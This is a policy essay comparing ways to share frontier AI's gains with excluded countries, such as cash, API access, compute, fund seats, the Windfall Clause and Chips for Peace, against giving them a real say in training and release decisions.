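# Sharing the Benefits of AI and Sharing Decisions About It

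## What can be shared: benefits, means and decisions

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The countries that host these developers, chiefly the United States and China, are the leading states. Most others are excluded states, which have no formal part in decisions about how developers train or release frontier systems. Those decisions still affect them, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal hack a hospital in Ghana as well as one in Ohio.

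Governments, companies and scholars have suggested responding to the countries left out by giving them a share of what AI produces, as money, computing power or use of the models, or by giving them a part in the decisions. People disagree about whether a share of the gains can replace a part in the decisions, and the disagreement begins with what the excluded countries are objecting to. These countries often object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a few actors have no right to make decisions about AI that bind or endanger everyone.

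### Who takes the decisions now

The three decisions that matter most here are whether to train a system, whether to release it, and who may use it. In the United States, the answers differ, and two changed in the summer of 2026.

Developers still make their own decisions about training. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Donald Trump expressly ruled out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing them. Companies have set most of the limits on training themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' safety policies, most of which name levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Even the debate about stopping is taking place inside companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI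 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether their strongest models can ever be released safely.

Companies also used to decide for themselves when to release their models. In the June order, Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit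 new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had to wait until July for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the outcome licensing in all but name. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of the administration, and a White House official has denied that the government approves releases at all. The word matters less than the fact that OpenAI held back a planned launch because officials asked it to.

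Anthropic and OpenAI had each picked the partners who got early use of their strongest cybersecurity models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate who those partners were. The companies still decide which countries get their ordinary products. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) noted that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their chatbots from Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

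So some power over frontier AI moved that summer from company offices to Washington. Brazilians and Kenyans have no standing in either place. Trump's order gives tasks to a long list of American officials and mentions no foreign government, and the directive to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners as such. International bodies do little to make up for this. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the members of the G7, the club of large rich democracies, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

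### Three kinds of benefit

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This excludes gains that spread through ordinary sales without any deliberate effort, though the researchers concede that such sales may deliver much of the benefit. They sort what a company or state might share into three kinds, following the order in which AI is made: development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds.

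Development resources are the means to build and run AI. They include data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods and, above all, computing power, or compute. States could pool compute, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. Of the three kinds, this one does the most for technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Each resource is of little use without the others. A country with chips but no engineers cannot do much with the chips, and engineers emigrate. By one count from 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

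Access to AI spares the receiver the cost of developing it. Access can mean a finished application or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It can also mean the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which anyone who has downloaded them can run independently. Price is one obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. The cost of a given amount of use has been falling quickly, but cheaper models don't help people without reliable internet access, who were about a third of the world's population when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

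A government could share the financial proceeds of AI by taxing AI profits and raising its aid budget. A group of states could run a global fund, or a company could sign a windfall clause, which is an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. One advantage of sharing money is that recipients can spend it on something other than AI, but getting donors to pay is hard. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that figure.

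Near the end of their report, Dennis and colleagues suggest that "Sharing Governance", by which they mean representing developing countries in the agreements that will shape AI, could count as a further form of benefit sharing. But benefits and governance are better defined separately, because if a vote is itself a benefit, nobody can sensibly ask whether benefits make up for the lack of a vote.

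### When a benefit becomes power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) draws a different distinction, between benefit sharing and power sharing. The essay considers what the United States might offer other countries in exchange for agreements on AI. He calls an offer benefit sharing if it leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, and power sharing if it significantly strengthens the receiver relative to the giver.

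Justen wants the distinction because benefits may be enough to bring countries into a coalition with common safety rules, called benefit-linked membership, but may not be enough to persuade a government to give up something large, such as its own advanced AI programme. His example is China, which might fear that the United States would take the concession, keep full control of a powerful technology and then go back on the deal. He suggests that only a share in the power itself might ease that fear.

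Justen admits that the line is "fuzzy". Money is his standard case of a benefit, yet a very lucrative payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power. Some fuzziness is hard to avoid because the line depends on the size of an effect, which is a matter of degree. For the same reason, two benefits of the same kind, among the three, can fall on different sides of the line. A few cloud credits for a university and enough chips to train a rival to the best American model are both development resources, but only the chips would worry the giver.

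Justen also lists "seats at the table" among the benefits that Washington could offer, but adds that seats with significant decision-making power are better treated as power sharing. That seems right, but applying the distinction requires finding out how much decision-making power a particular seat carries.

### A claim to gain and a claim to a say

Philosophers have distinguished more clearly between sharing gains and sharing decisions. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who both work at the frontier developer Google DeepMind, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. They give five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to do good when it takes little sacrifice, the unfairness of letting birthplace determine a person's prospects, what inventors owe for drawing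 on the world's common stock of knowledge, and the injustice of present global economic rules.

They distinguish the claim to benefit from two claims they are not arguing for, a right to say how the technology is governed and a demand that somebody control its risks. They think both probably also hold for many advanced technologies, but their five arguments do not depend on them.

People can benefit from a technology without having a say in decisions about it, as one of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's examples shows. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone. American drivers had no vote at Volvo, and it would be odd for them to complain about that. But the seat belt put nobody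 in America in danger. When a technology exposes outsiders to harm, they may feel they are owed more than a good product, and we can't judge from the seat-belt case whether they are right.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that markets, gifts and redistribution can each satisfy the claim, provided that people actually benefit. Decisions that a country had no part in could therefore fully satisfy this claim. A country could also vote on every release and remain as poor as before.

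### Two scales for a say

Voice is any recognised way of influencing a decision. Its strongest form is a decision right, which is a recognised power to take part in the decision. Decision rights range from a right to be consulted to a vote or a veto. The worth of a decision right depends on how strong it is and which decisions it covers.

A government's role in a decision can range from being informed, the weakest, through being consulted and voting, to holding a veto, the strongest. A government that is only informed learns what others have decided or are about to decide. This is hardly taking part, but the government can do little else without the information. When a government is consulted, the decision-maker has to listen to it. A government with a vote has some influence on the result but can still lose, and one with a veto can stop the decision alone.

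Some arrangements rank lower on this scale than their names suggest. The strongest of Justen's seats at the table carries what he calls "control rights" over frontier AI, but he describes these as some way for other states to contribute to deliberations while Washington keeps primary control, which is consultation. Britain already has a limited role of this kind. Its government's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5 in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic. This gave British officials knowledge of the model and a chance to report problems, but Anthropic made the decision to launch it and Washington made the decision to suspend it.

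The difference between advising and blocking has also come up in American politics. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for federal rules. Both would have experts examine the same models. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a model's deployment, while Anthropic's proposal, which borrows from aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

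How much power a vote gives a country depends largely on the voting rules. On a board of 21 members that decides by simple majority, one country needs ten allies to pass anything and may lose every time. If the board requires unanimity, the same country has a veto, but a veto can only block decisions. A country with a veto over release could not make a company train a model in its language or sell one at a price its schools can pay, although it might bargain for those things by threatening to use its veto.

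The other scale is what the decision is about. The low end is how a fund spends its money. The middle is the terms of access, which include the price, the permitted uses, the countries served, and the conditions under which the provider may cut a customer off. The high end is the training and release of the AI itself. A country can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, it might have a veto over every grant a fund makes but learn about a new frontier model only from the news. A phrase like "shared governance of AI's benefits" can easily give the false impression that a vote over a fund is also a vote over AI.

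### Five offers to one country

Suppose that an excluded state with no frontier developer of its own receives five offers from a leading state and its companies.

| Offer | Kind of benefit | Say over frontier AI or its proceeds | What the giver can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Financial proceeds | None | Later payments, but not money already paid |
| API access | Access to systems | None | All of it, at any time |
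| A local data centre | Development resources | None | New chips, repairs and software support, but not the building |
| A seat on a fund's board | None in itself | A vote on how the fund spends its money | Later contributions to the fund |
| A veto over release | None in itself | A veto on the release of frontier AI | The veto, by leaving the agreement or ignoring it |

Cash is safest for a country once it has arrived. Deciding how to spend it gives the country real freedom, but only over its own budget. A promise of annual payments can give the payer leverage over a government that has built clinics expecting the next year's transfer.

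API access is the easiest to lose. The directive of June 2026 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models. Anthropic complied although it disagreed with the order, so a receiver has to consider the giver's government as well as the giver. Dennis and colleagues worry that leading states could let other countries come to rely on their systems, then threaten to withdraw them unless those countries adopt certain policies. Downloaded weights would remove that threat, but the giver could no longer recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

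If the country owns the data centre, it can keep it and use it for its own purposes. A foreign company's data centre on local soil is closer to API access than to a gift. Chips age, and replacements may need an export licence from the leading state. The giver might also insist on monitoring or, one day, on controls inside the chips that limit what they can be used to train. Of the first three offers, a data centre with enough chips and few conditions is the most likely to cross Justen's line into power sharing. Even then, the country would gain the ability to make its own AI decisions, but no part in anyone else's.

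The board seat is the first item in the table that comes with a vote. If the fund is large, that vote may matter a great deal to the people the fund serves. But it does not affect what the contributing companies train next, and contributors who dislike the board's choices can send less money the following year.

Only the veto applies to the release of frontier AI, and it would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. Some of the staff in Mills' report were discussing whether to do this with future models. To control such models, the country would need a right over training or internal use. A promised veto could also be worth less than money already received, because the leading state might break its promise. Justen warns that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to break almost any commitment with few consequences.

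Suppose the country accepts the cash, the API access, the data centre and the board seat, and the leading state withdraws the veto. The country's people may be much better off, and it has a vote on how a fund spends money. But it has no more power than before to stop a company on another continent from releasing a system that could endanger it. It may still have a grievance, depending on whether its complaint was about what people receive, who decides, or both.

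## The case that material gain matters most

One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. For this reason, people who put material gain first would address an excluded country's lack of material benefits before its complaint about legitimacy, even if that complaint is sound. They argue that a family with no clinic nearby needs medicine and money more than it needs its government to have a vote on when an American company may release a model. On this view, a country that becomes much richer through AI it had no part in governing has gained the more important benefit.

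Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who cite the poverty figure, also describe a case from the history of medicine. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, and it became standard only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar design in 1723. The mothers and children who died in those years needed forceps, and a vote in the Chamberlens' business would have helped them only as a way of getting forceps.

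Votes on AI would also go to governments, many of which represent their poorest citizens poorly. A charity can send cash directly to a farmer's phone, while a minister's vote on an international board may do nothing for the farmer. Corrupt officials can steal aid too, but a donor who notices can sometimes send it another way.

### Five arguments for a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the claim to a share of the gains in detail, with five arguments, and they admit a limit to each one. But they do not themselves rank a share above a say in decisions.

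The argument from human rights goes back to 1948, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People also have rights to basics such as food, health care and schooling. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that if a technology is the only way to secure those basics, or the best practical way, somebody has a duty to provide it. On one common account, the duty falls first on a person's own government. If that government fails, the duty passes to others with the means to help, who may include the technology's developers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary for most of these purposes, and that people's claim to such help lapses once they have what they need for a decent life.

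The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It rests on a principle many people accept, that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little sacrifice to themselves ought to do it. One objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, which could be vast. They concede that some philosophers count the absolute cost instead, and they leave that dispute open. The objection seems weaker once a model exists, because sharing it costs far less than building it.

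Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a rich country, and neither child did anything to deserve it. If that is unfair, people who had better luck may have a duty to make things fairer, and technology is a powerful way to do so. Many people agree that it is unfair but deny that anyone who did not cause it has a duty to fix it. Critics can also ask why the remedy should be technology when cash might do more good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that large cash transfers are not happening. The objection about cash hardly matters for benefit sharing, since a share of AI profits is cash.

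Developers may also owe something for what they have used. Their systems rest on centuries of mathematics and science, and the industry relies on miners, teachers and taxpayers who see little of the profit. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from a public good don't usually have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this does not excuse AI companies, which collect and process public knowledge on an industrial scale. It is harder for them to show that developers owe this debt to everyone. A small child, or a fisherman on a remote island, may have contributed nothing to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions, so paying everybody is the surest way to pay the right people.

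The argument from global economic justice is that the rules of the world economy ought to be fair to everyone who lives under them, because they are coercive, nobody can opt out of them, and they shape people's lives from birth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the rules are unfair, citing trade rules that protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. Developers profit from this economy and have the means to correct some of its effects. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the main duty to reform it may well lie with wealthy states, and philosophers disagree about how much equality justice requires between countries.

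Together, these arguments make it hard to defend keeping all the gains, but they do not establish how much should be shared. Inventors may deserve a larger share than other people, and the "something significant" that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say everyone deserves could mean anything from a free app to a yearly income.

They also mention, but don't develop, a further argument that people exposed to a technology's risks may deserve compensation. This bears on the legitimacy complaint because compensation would address part of the objection about danger, though only part, since money can make up fairly well for a lost job but can do nothing for someone the technology has killed.

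### Judging power by its results

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a say in decisions as a separate claim, so anyone who puts material gain first has to explain why that claim is weaker. The American philosopher Richard Arneson offers an explanation known as instrumentalism. He denies that people have a basic moral right to a share of political power. He regards a vote as a small amount of power over other people, and he thinks only results can justify such power. In his view, the best political arrangement is the feasible one that does most to protect people's rights and make their lives go well. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives.

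An instrumentalist thinks Brazil has a claim to vote on the release of frontier models only if its vote would improve outcomes. On this view, if a few competent developers would do more for the world's poor than an assembly of 190 governments, the developers should keep the power to decide. People accept similar reasoning in ordinary life. Airline passengers, for example, do not vote on how to land the plane, and most would not want to. But unlike passengers, who chose to board, people in excluded states never chose to live with frontier AI.

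Under instrumentalism, companies must do more than share income, because harm also counts as a result. A developer that pays for clinics in Malawi and then releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic has not produced good results. Giving people a say in decisions can also improve results. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has had a major famine, and he explained that rulers who face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent one. If decision-makers tend to neglect people who cannot vote them out, an instrumentalist should want those people to have votes.

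So an instrumentalist has to establish whether benefits will reach people who have no power to demand them, and keep reaching them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will deliver these benefits, because poor countries lack much of the infrastructure needed to run AI. If they are right, somebody would have to promise to provide the benefits and keep that promise.

### How the Windfall Clause works

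The best-worked-out promise of this kind is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company has to sign before any enormous profits arrive, because the promise costs little while a windfall is still unlikely. A company that could already see one coming would have much more to lose by signing. In a shorter version, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing almost half a trillion dollars a year from 2060. Because the payments were so distant and improbable, they estimated the cost in 2019 at hundreds of millions of dollars, not much more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. Signing might also please staff and customers and make governments less inclined to seize the profits later.

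*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) supports the point about timing with a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. In the model, when no company has a clear lead, there is often a version of the clause that raises every company's expected payoff and makes the race safer. So, at least in theory, companies could have a reason to sign.

The trigger depends on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues use a share of world output because a fixed sum could come to seem small if AI made the whole economy much larger. They treat annual profits of 1% of gross world product as a windfall. They count profits before income tax across the whole corporate group, so that a company cannot avoid the trigger by moving its earnings to a subsidiary.

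The payments then rise in bands, as income tax does in many countries. A company pays the higher rate only on profit that falls in the higher band, so earning more never leaves it worse off. O'Keefe and colleagues apply their illustrative rates to a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
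|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit, and almost all of the payment would come from the 20% band. The main purpose of the 1% band is to get the company used to paying, give the recipients time to set themselves up, and make it harder for the company to say later that it never meant to be bound.

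### What the companies would owe now

Anthropic would owe nothing. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, and losses fall in the 0% band. It had made an operating profit the quarter before, but even its annual revenue would be below the profit level at which payments begin. Gross world product is very roughly $120 trillion, so that level is about $120 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which would come to $68 billion over four such quarters.

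OpenAI does not appear to be any closer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, describes both companies as struggling to make a profit.

Google is the exception, because the formula counts all of a group's profits, not only those from AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, and more before tax. Even the after-tax profit was more than 0.1% of that year's world output. Under the illustrative rates, Alphabet would have owed 1% of the excess, which is a few hundred million dollars, or a few cents for each person alive. Most of that money would have come from advertising.

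O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause for an extreme future that they considered unlikely, so small payments today are not a design fault, but they do make the clause a poor answer to poverty now. A company can also become immensely valuable long before it owes anything under the clause. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) cites reports that value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues considered tying payments to market value instead, which would cover such a company, but a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

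### Who would hold the money

The company would pay a separate body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor and sketch in three versions. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to choose the projects that do the most good. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals, and its board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person as an equal beneficiary, and the beneficiaries could hold its trustees legally accountable.

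O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some voice in how the distributor uses the money, and suggest that the public might elect some of the people who run it. This would give the public a say only over spending. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause would leave advanced AI under private control, and say they largely avoid the more complex question of who should control it.

An organisation called the Windfall Trust now exists. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes the original idea of holding assets for all humanity and paying a basic income to the poorest people first, so that the world's lowest incomes would steadily rise. It also lists legal forms the project wanted to look into, from a trust in Guernsey to a waqf, a perpetual endowment under Islamic law.

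The Trust's recent output is mostly research and policy advice. It has published an atlas of policies for governments that face economic disruption from AI, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* promises them more tools. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists the Trust's national working groups among policy projects. *The Missing Institution*, an essay by Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, keeps to the original ambition and argues for a global dividend system, though the Trust has no windfall to distribute yet.

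The companies have also begun to make other kinds of promises. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026. At the valuations Diamandis gives, those shares would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, while Anthropic would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. He adds that the pledge needs stockholders' approval, and that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline.

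Most of the other proposals would benefit Americans. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* compares Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for a tax on AI companies' equity with President Trump's interest in voluntary government stakes. Both would share the gains with US citizens, and the Trust warns that both raise questions about international inequality. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout, what a federal scheme did for children* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give American adults a stake in technology stocks. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported that most Americans want AI companies to hand over half their stock.

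Someone in Nigeria would get nothing from a fund for US citizens, however large. This is a serious failing for a view that puts the world's worst off first, and it helps explain why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a promise that crossed borders. Global proposals, such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global fund for AI, have less backing. Private giving may reach further. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as global health. Their gifts could save a great many lives abroad, but the donors would choose the causes.

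Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a US wealth fund partly as insurance against regulation. If he is right, the companies are offering a share of the gains partly so that people will ask for less control.

### A payer who can stop

A donor who alone decides whether to pay can stop without anyone else's agreement. Some philosophers object to this kind of dependence even if the payments never end, but the practical danger is serious enough on its own, because a bad quarter or a new chief executive in San Francisco could end the payments.

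OpenAI has already changed one promise of this sort. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a model for one variant of their clause. OpenAI dropped it when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit may do better or worse under the new terms, but the public that was supposed to benefit had no vote on them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some power because they supervise charities, and after talks with them OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the company.

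That episode supports the main reply to the objection, that the right legal form can bind a payer without giving anyone a vote over AI. The Windfall Clause relies on a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a court would judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. Shareholders would have about three years from then to challenge it. After that, a court would be very reluctant to cancel payments to a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

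English courts may be less helpful. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, explains that a distributor suing before the windfall arrived would have to prove what it stood to lose. A judge might dismiss future AI profits as speculation and award very little. The company could then either pay a large share of its profits or break the contract with a good chance of paying almost nothing. It could also sell its technology early to a buyer that had never signed the clause.

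Handing over shares in advance avoids much of this trouble. Once a trust owns the shares outright, the company can't take them back. Even a promise of shares is safer than a promise of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more likely to order a company to deliver them. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the shares nonvoting, unlike some versions of Nick Bostrom's open investment model, in which people around the world could invest in the developers. A trust with nonvoting shares comes closest to what defenders of material gain need, because it would give people in excluded states a legal claim on the profits of frontier AI but no power over the AI.

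Anthropic's pledge would meet this standard only in part. If the company transfers the first 5% outright, it will not be able to take the shares back. The board can decide against the further 2% steps.

Nonvoting shares would also give the trust only limited protection. The trust could not make the company pay a dividend or stop it from issuing new shares that reduced the value of the trust's own. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a signatory sell new investors shares that carry a better claim to the windfall than the trust's, because the company might otherwise struggle to raise money. The directors would still have legal duties to the trust as a shareholder, and the trust might be able to sell its shares for cash.

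The harder problem is the government of the company's home country. A private contract cannot override a tax, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. They would let a fair global tax replace payments under the clause, but not a badly designed national one. Congress could still tax most of the windfall and spend the money at home, or forbid payments to countries it disliked. Trusts in several countries would protect money that had already left the United States, but not profits still there. A beneficiary in Nairobi might be able to sue the trustees, and perhaps the company, but could not vote for the Congress that could take the windfall first.

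## The case for trading benefits for restraint

A promise of benefits may last longer if the state providing them would lose something by stopping, whereas a donor can often stop giving and lose nothing. Under benefit-linked membership, leading states would provide access to AI, money or protection in exchange for restraint by other states. Those states would join a group, accept its safety rules and help keep dangerous AI from spreading, and they would receive the benefits for as long as they kept the rules.

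Leading states have a reason to want this trade, because one country that ignores safety rules can endanger all the countries that follow them. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which all states may gain if everyone keeps to common standards, yet each may be tempted to ignore them, especially if it fears that they will hold back its own AI industry. Giving benefits only to states that keep the standards could outweigh that temptation. The usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

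### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is one of the more detailed proposals for such a trade. O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undermining either effort. The safety rules would cover only models that could contribute to a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments would find the developers of such models by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

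Members in the Global South could choose among benefits including subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training, and cash. In return, they would give up the freedom to host an unregulated frontier developer or to pass advanced chips and dangerous models to non-members. A country with no such developer would lose little today, though it might lose more later.

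The group's power would come from controlling the supply of chips. The United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, so together they could cut off chips to a state that refused to join or broke the rules. An expelled member would lose access to frontier hardware and software.

Members would negotiate the safety standards, a central organisation would issue them, and each government would write them into its own law. O'Keefe wants the countries likely to receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when the group decides on those benefits. For the rest of the package, including the safety rules, he asks only that they be well represented from the beginning. He does not say how many votes they would have. He also expects the most influential members, such as the United States, to use their intelligence services, courts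 and diplomats against members that fall short. A poor country could therefore have much less say over the rules it had to keep than over the benefits it received.

### A shared supplier and two draft treaties

An earlier proposal separated the benefits from the rules. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and pass it on to people the market serves badly. It would resemble Gavi, the alliance that supplies vaccines to poor countries. More speculatively, they suggested it could offer its technology to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military development.

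Another body, which they called an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set the safety standards. They left its membership and voting rules open. They noted that a small group of like-minded states could decide faster but might find it harder to recruit other countries later.

Ho and colleagues also recognized that a model powerful enough to make joining worthwhile might be too dangerous to share. In 2023 this was largely a worry about future systems. Three years later, the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

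Two draft treaties put far more weight on restraint. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban every party, including the leading states, from developing or using AI above a set amount of computation. The initial limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps performed by a computer. The draft has one sentence on benefits, in which states promise to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute them globally. It specifies no sum, deadline or recipient. But all the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and they would negotiate to create an agency with the power to change it.

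*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same limit on new training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement would also restrict research on more powerful AI, and inspectors would monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that resisted could face sanctions.

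The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing this agreement. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might join later. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer decision-makers could change the agreement faster, and that speed matters because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Kenya would have to accept inspections and limits on research with no promise of a seat.

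Even so, Kenya might reasonably prefer this agreement to a large payment. Both draft treaties would stop leading states from training the systems that endanger everyone else, which no payment can do. Under Chips for Peace, by contrast, American companies could keep building frontier AI under common standards, so Kenya would rely on those standards and on the US government's willingness to enforce them.

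### When joining is worth it

A state has to compare what a group promises with what it could expect on its own path, whether that means building its own AI, buying from a rival supplier or simply ignoring the rules. In the simplest case, it should join if

*chance that the benefit arrives × value of the benefit > value of its own path*

Suppose the promised benefit is worth 60 and the state's own path is worth 40. If the state is certain to receive the benefit, it gains 20 by joining. If it has only an even chance, joining is worth 30 and the state should refuse. Joining is the better choice only if the chance exceeds 40/60, or two thirds.

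The calculation assumes that a state which gives up its own path and then receives no benefit is left with nothing. That is often too pessimistic, and a good agreement can leave the state with more. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt an advanced AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. If the halted programme would still be worth 20, the state in the example needs only an even chance of receiving the benefit, because half of 60 plus half of 20 is 40. Justen also suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds something valuable and a side that breaks the agreement forfeits it. A deposit worth 20 to the state would have the same effect.

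Other measures would raise the chance that promises are kept. Justen lists inspections by an international body, treaties that Congress ratifies, penalties agreed in advance, and a record of keeping earlier promises. He suggests that the United States start building this record soon with smaller commitments. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to doubt new promises because so many donors have missed the UN's aid target.

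The condition leaves out the value of other countries' restraint, which a state might enjoy without joining. Proposals of this kind therefore usually reserve some benefits for members and threaten to cut off outsiders' access to chips. The threat works by lowering the value of the state's own path.

### Why the promise weakens as the leader pulls ahead

Early in a race, the leading state shares benefits in return for restraint that the other state can still withhold. Ten years later, the other state's engineers may have emigrated and its chips may be out of date, so the leader would lose little by ending the arrangement. Justen calls credibility a key challenge for these agreements. He warns that a leader far ahead could break its promises with few consequences because of the wealth and weapons that AI might bring it. The belief that this could happen would be enough for other governments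 to refuse a deal that would have suited everyone.

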